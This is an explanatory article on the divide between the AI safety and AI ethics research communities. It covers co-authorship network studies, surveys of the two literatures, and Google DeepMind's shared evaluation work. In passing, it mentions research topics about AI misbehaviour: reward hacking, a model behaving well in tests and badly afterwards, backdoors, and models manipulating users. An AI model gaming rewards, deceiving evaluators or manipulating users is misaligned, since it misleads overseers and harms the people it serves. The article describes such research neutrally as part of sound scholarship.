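# Workplaces where AI safety and AI ethics researchers work side by side

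## The two research communities and the kinds of workplace they share

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) fall mostly into two communities. The AI safety community works mainly on the danger that AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended, escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability, rights and the social harms of AI in use. The two groups seldom write papers together, and they have quarrelled in public for years. Even so, AI companies, government institutes, the EU AI Office and a few universities employ people from both. Here, "shared workplace" means any such employer, whether the two groups form one team or work in neighbouring ones. Nobody has directly tested whether a shared workplace changes whom the employer hires, what its researchers study or how hostile the two communities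 are to each other.

### What each community studies and where it publishes

The safety community grew out of philosophy. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became more intelligent than humans. They were concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues turned that concern into engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of these is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Much of the community's work is called alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. A typical question is whether a model could behave well during tests and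 badly afterwards, and whether its written reasoning would reveal this.

The ethics community grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. A typical question is whether a lending system turns down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another, and what recourse those applicants have. According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system does harm, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers point to historical inequities that the system reproduces on a larger scale.

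*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) came up almost only in the safety papers. Several problems appeared in both sets but were often approached differently. For instance, researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, but ethics researchers ask whether people receive an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it.

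Ethics researchers have two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which date from 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. They publish at general machine-learning conferences, as preprints, on laboratory websites and on forums such as LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their count of papers, so it probably misses more of the safety field than of the ethics field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers to fill that gap, but warn that they may still have missed what happens on the forums. A newer conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, is open to both communities, and Roytburg and Miller (2026) published the final version of *Mind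 the Gap!* in its proceedings.

The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are less clearly separated than the conferences. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He would also drop the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" issues, since many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. In a thought experiment in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), it means preventing any harm from AI, which makes a specialist in biased hiring software a safety expert. If it means preventing only future catastrophes, the same specialist's projects automatically lose priority, and governments leave such people out of their deliberations on safety. An employer that opens a "safety" department has to choose one of these meanings, if only by whom it hires.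 Companies usually call work on fairness, harm reduction, review and compliance "responsible AI", a term Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use for both fields together.

The debate about AI also includes more than these two communities. McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR. Häggström adds the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The two-way division is still useful for describing workplaces because it roughly matches how employers divide their teams.

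### What each side holds against the other

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who quotes the remark, finds it exaggerated but truer than one might wish. The quarrel reached a wider public in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the societal risks of AI.

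Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) were among these critics. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. Their objection, the distraction complaint, was that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" steered attention away from harm already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

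Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the complaint out as a formal argument. Talk of existential risk, it runs, brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns both companies' public messages and politicians' bills towards the future. If it has those effects, it distracts from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues put most of their pressure on the claim about causes. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.)

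The complaint is based on the idea that attention and money come from a fixed pool, so whatever one field gains, the other loses. Häggström points out that the pool could also grow, because alarm about catastrophe might make people take every kind of AI harm more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, ratings of the expected impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short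 of statistical significance after correction, but there was no such fall in a later, larger experiment.

That is decent evidence about newspaper readers, but it doesn't show how funders and research directors behave. Inside a single employer, the fixed pool looks more realistic, since a director who gives a post to one team cannot give it to another. This is an inference from how budgets work, as Hoes and Gilardi did not study employers.

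Safety researchers, in turn, have a two-part complaint about ethics research. One part is about tractability, or whether engineers can use what ethics researchers tell them. Roytburg and Miller call it the "Scoping Argument", which holds that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right but too vague to change how anyone builds or trains a model. Writers on ethics concede much of this. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) says that knowing fairness matters does not tell an engineer how to design a fair system, and that hundreds of published guidelines have not closed the gap.

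An instruction to "be fair" doesn't specify which standard of fairness a system should meet. For example, a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups. In one group 60 would repay, and in the other 30 would. If the bank's system approves exactly those who would repay, it meets a standard called equal opportunity, because every creditworthy applicant gets a loan. But it fails a test for disparate impact, which compares approval rates, because it approves 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

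Many practitioners do not know that there is a choice to make between these two measures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found repeated reports of people who wanted to use fairness software but did not understand the difference. Staff with a background in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn principles into guidance for technical teams. But the review also suggests that fairness work can become engineering. Early studies describe improvised fairness testing, sometimes starting from a chat at the water cooler, while studies since 2023 describe established in-house procedures and some developers who test for fairness out of habit. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

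Ethics researchers also have a reply based on principle, which is that AI practitioners treat social problems as technical and formal ones. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) surveys work from software engineering and the human sciences, and this is the most common criticism in the human sciences work, appearing in 20 articles. In the bank example, these critics would ask why one group contains half as many people able to repay, a question that can't be answered by adjusting the model.

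The other part of the complaint is that ethics researchers overlook the largest risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention but that replacement by smarter machines is the more serious threat. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday, relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics answer that the likelihood is negligible. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". This is a factual disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, so more civility would not resolve it.

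The hostility may come mostly from one side. Häggström concluded that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had set out to describe two camps that accuse each other equally. In his experience, safety researchers rarely object to ethics work itself but are annoyed by the insistence that they stop talking. He places himself mostly on the safety side and relies on his reading and conversations rather than a systematic count.

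### Four ways to house both communities

Employers that have staff from both communities arrange them in different ways.

- One mixed team, whose members work on the same projects: at Google DeepMind, researchers from both communities have written joint papers on how to evaluate AI models.
- Neighbouring teams under one manager: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had a group on societal impacts alongside groups that test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.
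- Separate units of one employer: the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU AI Act, has kept AI safety and regulatory compliance in different units.
- An umbrella institute over independent centres: the University of Cambridge brought its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, home to much work on AI ethics, together under an Institute for Technology and Humanity.

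Employers do not always fit one description, and a reorganisation can quickly move them from one to another. The type of workplace determines how much the two groups have to do with each other. Members of a mixed team must agree on what to test and what to report, but researchers in two centres with the same parent organisation may share little beyond its name, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call compartmentalized coexistence.

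### What would count as an effect

An effect on team make-up would show in whom an employer hires, keeps and loses. Good evidence would include staff lists from before and after teams merge, or job advertisements for social scientists from a group that used to recruit only engineers. A staff list from a single date is weak evidence because it cannot show what the team would have looked like otherwise.

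Research agendas are better documented because researchers publish. The strongest sign would be a change in what individual researchers study after they start working beside the other community. For example, a specialist in dangerous capabilities might begin to test for discrimination, or a fairness researcher might take up the oversight of autonomous systems. Joint papers are also evidence, but a new department name is not unless the work changes too.

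Hostility is the hardest of the three to observe. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the disputes play out on social media, at conferences, in preprints and in public wagers between researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for open confrontation in published papers and found it in only a small minority. But colleagues who dislike each other have reasons not to show it in print, and an employer may discourage public rows, so the lack of confrontation in papers is poor evidence that researchers get along. Surveys of attitudes or long observation inside a workplace would provide better evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say questions about the communities themselves need anthropological and sociological fieldwork, which they did not attempt.

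The available evidence consists of case histories, publication records and analogies from other fields. Case histories show what happened at one employer, usually from several causes. Publication records cover thousands of researchers but show only collaboration that led to a paper. The analogies come from research on other groups, such as psychologists' studies of whether contact reduces prejudice, and AI researchers may differ from the people in those studies.

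All three kinds of evidence are open to selection effects, which are differences that arise from who joins a workplace rather than from how working there changes them. Suppose researchers rate their respect for the other community from 0 to 10, and the average is 7 at a mixed institute and 4 at institutes with only one community. If the mixed institute's staff already averaged 7 when they applied, because people who scorn the other community do not apply for jobs beside it, then working there did not produce the three-point difference.

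Surveying the same people before they join and again some years later would help show whether working together changes their views of each other. Studying a reorganisation that staff did not choose, such as one that puts two existing teams under one manager, would also help. Even then, those who most dislike their new colleagues may resign, and a survey of the people who stayed would show a friendlier workplace even if no one had changed their mind.

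## How often safety and ethics researchers write papers together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together, but less often than with people from their own field. Two studies have tried to measure the gap between the fields using publication records. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how authors in each field discuss the other. Both found a wide gap, although several of the headline figures measure something narrower than they appear to. Neither tested whether two researchers with the same employer are more likely to bridge the gap.

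### Counting co-authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". The keywords also matched many unrelated papers. In a trial on 225 papers, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for the safety list and 56 per cent for the ethics list. So they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts of all 11,831 papers that contained a keyword and discard those with a different main topic. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 109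 and the other with 113. The filtering left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper then received a score, which is the number of safety keywords divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 count as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 count as pure ethics, and the 609 in between count as mixed. Authors received scores in the same way, from all their papers combined. The network of authors leaves out everyone with only one paper and links any two of the remaining 4,564 people who have written a paper together.

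Of these repeat authors, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328 are mixed. The mixed authors, 51 per cent of the total, have used the vocabulary of both fields, which is evidence against two completely separate camps. But a safety researcher counts as mixed after using a single ethics keyword in one abstract, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one. The keyword lists are also broad. "Explainability" and "testing" are safety keywords, and "deepfakes" and "copyright" are ethics keywords, so an author can count as mixed without ever having met anyone from the other community.

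### What the 83.1 per cent measures

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join people of the same group, is 83.1 per cent. Suppose three safety researchers have each written with the other two, which makes three ties. Among three ethics researchers, one has written with each of the other two, which makes two more. One safety researcher has also written a paper with one ethics researcher. Five of the six ties are within a group, so homophily in this network is about 83.3 per cent.

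| Part of the network | Ties that involve it | Ties within one group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Safety researchers | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Ethics researchers | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The figure for everyone is higher than the figure for either group because the tie between C and D counts once in the overall total but lowers the figures of both groups. The overall figure isn't an average of the other two, so it doesn't have to fall between them.

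The real results follow the same pattern. Overall, 83.1 per cent of ties are within a group, compared with 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties. The two group figures imply about 2.77 ties between safety researchers and 2.14 between ethics researchers for every tie between the groups. That puts 4.92 of every 5.92 ties within a group, or 83.1 per cent.

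The match is so exact that mixed authors, who make up half the network, cannot have been counted as a third group. Leaving them out does not explain the numbers either, because homophily among pure authors would be 100 per cent by definition. Under the scoring rule, pure safety authors have no papers with ethics keywords and pure ethics authors have none with safety keywords, so the two cannot have shared a paper. The calculation probably assigned each mixed author to the side with more of that person's keywords, but Roytburg and Miller do not describe such a step. Their code and data are public, so readers could check.

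The 83.1 per cent should be compared with about 50 per cent, because in two groups of similar size, researchers would form about half their ties within their own group even if they ignored field. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, the shuffled networks almost never showed as much homophily as the real one.

This test has a weakness, because the labels and the ties come from the same papers. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores and make them more likely to get the same label, which builds in some homophily. Shuffling the labels removes both this effect and any real preference for one's own field, so the comparison can't separate them. A fairer test would label each author from papers other than the one that creates the tie. The divide would probably still appear, given how little the two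 fields' topics overlap, but the figure could be well below 83.1 per cent.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose to 90.7 per cent. Researchers with fewer collaborators seem to write papers with people from the other field less often.

### Links through other people

Two researchers who have never written together may still share a co-author, who could introduce them or pass on ideas. Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between researchers in steps, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two.

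| Pair of authors | Linked within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are linked within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent if labels were assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0 per cent. Ethics research is itself loosely connected, which explains some of the apparent distance between the two communities. Within seven steps, the figure for cross-field pairs is only one percentage point below the average for pairs within a field, a difference that is not statistically significant.

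The benchmark of 21.5 per cent also looks too high. The average for the three kinds of pair, weighted by the number of each, is about 18.6 per cent. The random relabelling probably included the mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more links. Cross-field pairs fall less than two points short of 18.6 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the two fields depends on a few people. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they kept the network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the share was still 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the divide between the fields, because well-connected people lie on most of the short paths between any two groups. The difference is somewhat larger for the top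 1 per cent, who lie on 58.0 per cent of the paths with the real labels and 52.9 per cent with the shuffled ones.

The same applies to their claim that the connection is fragile. After they removed 200 leading authors, the share for the top 5 per cent fell to 50.8 per cent, but it also fell in the relabelled networks, to 47.5 per cent. An employer that loses its best-connected researcher may well lose links to the other field, but it would probably lose links within the researcher's own field at a similar rate.

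### Whether authors discuss the other field

People can take another field seriously without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in 3,555 papers, 19 of which they left out because no full text was online. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the authors address the other field's positions, and integration is how far they bring the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

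| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

In compartmentalized coexistence, authors set the other field's concerns beside their own without debating them. Inside a company, one team might handle fairness and another alignment, with nobody asking how the two affect each other. In critical bridging, authors work on a problem both fields share and are open about where they disagree. Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's approach outright. For example, some ethics researchers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume systems that work much better than the ones in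 use.

Overall, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring does not distinguish refusal from silence. They told the language model that shared topics and methods do not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about a standard alignment technique is classed as disengaged unless its authors discuss what safety researchers think. Most papers in any science do not discuss a neighbouring field's positions, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare AI safety and ethics with another pair of fields. The figure is good evidence that the two communities rarely debate openly in print, but weak evidence that they avoid each other on purpose.

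Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are about twice as likely to fall under coexistence or bridging. This fits Häggström's impression that most demands for the other side to step back come from ethics researchers, but the numbers are small, with 26 confrontational papers from ethics and 6 from safety. Forty per cent of safety papers mention ethics and 25 per cent of ethics papers mention safety, though most of these mentions are in passing.

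To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put into one of the three rare modes, and 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own ratings if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their ratings were no longer independent of the model's.

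The check on disengaged papers was also limited. If one in every hundred papers the model marked as disengaged was actually engaged, correcting the errors would add about 34 papers to the rare modes, which total only 163.

### Why the fields meet over value alignment

Value alignment, or how to make AI systems act on human values, is the topic that most clearly sets the bridging and confrontational papers apart from the rest. A common safety method for this is reward modelling. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first model.

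Anyone who builds a reward model has to decide whose preferences it should learn, a question ethics researchers were already asking. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters like a blunt answer and the other 30, who come from a different culture, find it offensive. A reward model that learns the majority's choice will train the system to give answers that offend the minority. Safety researchers have to deal with this before their method is finished, and ethics researchers get a specific mechanism to criticise or improve.

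Reward modelling appears in 25 per cent of the bridging papers and 38 per cent of the confrontational ones. About 31 per cent of each group deal with moral reasoning, the nearest equivalent topic on the ethics side. Both figures are around 10 per cent for disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as which moral reasoning a system should follow. In confrontational papers, researchers doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target for training. A manager who puts both communities on a value alignment project might therefore get cooperation or a quarrel.

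By contrast, technical work on robustness, which aims to make models withstand attacks and unusual inputs, is the subject of 20 per cent of disengaged papers but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational ones. This may be because engineers can make a model harder to attack without first deciding whose values it should follow. Yet the two fields' safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and recommend joint studies of such conflicts.

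Evaluation falls somewhere in between. Researchers from both fields doubt that current tests support the claims based on them, and about three-quarters of each field's papers in the rare modes touch on the theme. But work on safety tests and benchmarks is most common in the coexistence papers, appearing in 67 per cent of them compared with 49 per cent of the bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for bridging is a joint account of what tests can establish.

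The two fields may also be moving closer. The titles and abstracts of their papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar, may explain some of the recent change.

### A joint conference and the insularity of companies

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to give both communities one professional body and one conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it among existing efforts to bridge the two fields. Roytburg and Miller praise its mission but point out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give parallel tracks that never meet as an example of compartmentalized coexistence. To avoid this, Roytburg and Miller propose joint tracks, review panels with members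 from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Neither pair measured whether the conference has led to more joint papers.

A conference may also do little for researchers who rarely write with outsiders. Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science posted on LessWrong a co-authorship network of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers in the network, but they ranked far below leading universities on a measure of ties to well-connected partners. This suggests that the companies' researchers write mostly with one another.

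If so, a company's hiring matters more than a university's, because a university safety researcher can find an ethicist elsewhere, while a company researcher may depend on having one as a colleague. This is an inference, since the network contains only safety papers and does not measure ties to ethics researchers. It is also a small, hand-picked sample of what safety researchers regard as their canon, and readers objected that it leaves out hundreds of papers, many from fellowship programmes. Thieser has said a comparison with a larger, less selective set of papers is planned.

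### How the data could test the effect of an employer

Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, offer a template for the missing test. They studied 2,860 authors who write about teams of humans and AI systems, using a statistical model that estimates how several features separately affect the odds that two people have written together. A shared institution multiplied the odds by 967, and a shared subject area by 70. These multiples are so large partly because only 0.2 per cent of all possible pairs had ever written together. In 2022 authors tended to work across institutions, but by 2025 they clustered heavily within them.

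Applying the same approach to safety and ethics research would require adding each author's employer at the time of each paper to Roytburg and Miller's data. The model would then need to estimate the effect of a shared employer separately for pairs of researchers in the same field and pairs with one researcher from each field.

Suppose that having the same employer raises the chance that two safety researchers write a paper together from 0.5 to 10 per cent, a twentyfold increase. If it also raises the chance for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 per cent, a shared workplace helps both kinds of pair equally. If it raises that chance only to 0.3 per cent, colleagues still write mostly within their own field, even though they write with the other field three times as often as researchers with different employers do.

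Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data would allow a simpler comparison between employers. They collected many of their safety papers from 35 organisations. Some of these, such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, also employ ethics researchers, while others, such as Redwood Research, concentrate on safety. If shared workplaces encourage bridging, the mixed employers should have a higher share of bridging papers. But the safety side has only 38 bridging papers, so most employers would have one or none.

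A positive result in either test could still come from selection, because employers may recruit people who already write together or are already interested in both fields. Studying researchers who change jobs would provide better evidence. If someone first writes a paper with a researcher from the other field two years after moving to a mixed workplace, and similar people who did not move write no such papers, the move is a plausible cause. Experiments on co-location in other sciences can separate cause from selection more reliably.

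## Google DeepMind's joint evaluation work and the transfer of its responsibility team

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, employs both AI safety and AI ethics researchers, and some of them have written together about how to test AI systems. In August 2026, news came out that Google would move about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of its models out of the laboratory and into the division that handles lobbying. Some of them tried to avoid the move. The move may show what happens when an employer separates people who used to work side by side.

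### How DeepMind divided the work

*We want AI to benefit the world*, an older page on DeepMind's website, described two neighbouring groups. The technical safety teams worked on specification, robustness and assurance, which roughly means giving a system the right goal, keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions and checking what it does. DeepMind Ethics & Society employed ethicists and policy researchers to study how AI would affect the public.

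The division between safety and ethics work became less clear in 2024. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, DeepMind set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, who also ran a safety laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisation worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, as well as harmful medical advice and the amplification of bias. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". DeepMind researchers including Laura Weidinger, William Isaac and Iason Gabriel also studied AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them.

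Two councils review this work. In *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which judges research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it. An AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, deals with extreme risks from future systems. A separate body, the Launch Review forum, approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

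At DeepMind, "responsibility" covers more than the fairness and compliance work the word usually suggests. King told Axios, in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), that DeepMind would not launch a model without adequate safeguards if it had reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold beyond which a model could do severe harm. King added that no model had reached the threshold yet.

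### Testing the model, its users and society

In October 2023 the sociotechnical researchers published a framework for testing AI models that safety and ethics researchers could both use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Marchal and colleagues, 2023) starts from the system safety principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. The paper proposes sociotechnical evaluation, which tests a system together with its users and social setting, at three layers.

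Their main example was misinformation. In capability evaluation, researchers test the model by itself, asking it factual questions and counting the false answers. In human interaction evaluation, they study whether people using the model notice the errors or believe them, and whether some groups of users fare worse than others. In systemic impact evaluation, they study what happens after many people have adopted the system, such as whether false claims spread and whether the public loses trust in its news sources.

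A model can look safer at one layer of evaluation than at another. Suppose model A answers 10 out of 100 health questions falsely and model B only 6. On a capability test, B looks safer. But B writes more confidently, so users believe five of its six false answers and only four of A's ten, which means B misleads them more often. Neither test measures the damage that follows. It may be small if most people check with a doctor before acting, but it could be much larger than either test suggests if they pass the advice on to friends.

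Findings at one layer can also warn of problems at the next. According to the paper, a system's worse performance for some user groups may be an early sign of unequal effects on those groups across society, which is a long-standing concern of ethics researchers.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected all the tests for social and ethical risks known to a wide range of researchers across the industry. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports the results and suggests who should do most of the testing at each layer.

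| Layer | Question about misinformation | Who is best placed to test | Share of existing tests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often are the model's answers false? | Model developers | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Do users believe the false answers? | Application developers and public authorities | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Do false beliefs spread and trust decline? | Outside parties, including the wider public | 5.3% |

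For every test of how people interact with a system, there were about nine tests of the model alone. The tests also dealt mostly with text and often defined harm narrowly. Tests for harmful representation, for instance, typically looked for stereotyped links between occupations and genders and missed other kinds.

The percentages measure how many tests existed, not how good they were or how often anyone ran them. Some imbalance is expected, because developers can cheaply rerun written questions on each new model, while a user study takes time and requires recruiting people and getting their consent. Still, the shortage was so large that developers in 2023 could say little about whether the errors they counted were hurting anyone.

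If model developers are mainly responsible for capability tests, as the framework proposes, a laboratory has less reason to employ people who study users, and still less to employ people who study institutions. But Google develops both models and applications, so by the framework's logic it also has a large part in testing human interaction.

### What became of the framework

Other researchers took up the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses them to discuss human label variation, which is disagreement among the people who label data for language models. Their use in papers does not show that testing has changed. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) still criticises many evaluations for concentrating on the technical side and neglecting the human one. This is a judgement rather than a new count, so it cannot show whether the 85.6 per cent has gone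 up or down.

A more specific sign of influence inside Google is a new critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which the company describes in its *Progress Report*. This threshold concerns a model's ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in direct conversation. It is part of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, which also cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google says the threshold builds on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.

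Manipulation is hard to judge from a model's text alone, since it depends on how the text affects the reader. Sociotechnical researchers had been asking this kind of question about human interaction, and it became part of DeepMind's process for managing catastrophic risk. This is the best example at DeepMind of a topic moving from the ethics community to the safety community. It is less certain that the move required a shared workplace, because safety researchers had their own reasons to worry about manipulative AI and could have read the same research elsewhere.

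### What carries over from bias tests to weapons tests

In April 2024, DeepMind researchers argued for joint work in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., 2024), which described how the company had tested its Gemini models. Its authors came from both AI safety and AI ethics. Lisa Anne Hendricks, Gabriel and Isaac had co-written a paper on representation in AI evaluations for the 2023 FAccT conference. Sebastian Farquhar had worked on methods for discovering what a language model knows, a typical alignment problem, and Allan Dafoe had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. The version on DeepMind's website (Weidinger, Shevlane et al., 2024) also lists Toby Shevlane, who had written on testing models for extreme risks.

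They mainly argue that, although different research communities study established harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, and emerging ones, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, testing for both is "largely a shared enterprise". They say methods, infrastructure and institutions all carry over from one to the other.

One method that carries over between ethics and safety work is to keep development evaluations separate from assurance evaluations. Engineers run development evaluations repeatedly while building a model, to see whether it is improving. Assurance evaluations come before a decision on release and use prompts that the development team has never seen. Without this separation, a model could score well because the test questions had leaked into its training data, or because engineers had tuned it to the test. Either problem would spoil a test for racial bias just as it would a test for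 bioweapons knowledge.

Another shared problem is validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers cannot test a model in another language just by translating English prompts, because many harms take different forms in different cultures. They also warn that results from artificial tests may not hold in ordinary use. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon have the same weakness, because a model might pass a written virology exam without being much help to someone working in a laboratory.

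The two councils request work as well as review it. Reviewers of early models that handled both images and text found that DeepMind lacked good ways to measure discrimination across different combinations of inputs and outputs. Teams then adopted existing tests and developed new ones. External testers also examined the models, and a research ethics committee reviewed studies that would expose human raters to harmful content.

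The examples are believable, but most come from bias research. Weidinger and colleagues trace bias testing through three generations of DeepMind models, from Gopher to Sparrow to Gemini, and name a multiple-choice benchmark for bias. They give no comparable case of a technique from bias research improving a weapons test, or the reverse. They also don't compare tests designed by mixed groups with tests designed by one community alone. Their evidence that collaboration helped is the testimony of participants who worked for the company whose methods they were describing.

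DeepMind looks for risks partly by foresight and partly by monitoring incidents after release. Monitoring suits harms that happen often and do limited damage, such as insulting stereotypes, because each case helps engineers correct the next version. It probably carries over badly to safety work, where it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack to find out whether a test was good enough. Safety researchers must therefore rely much more on foresight, and their forecasts are harder to check.

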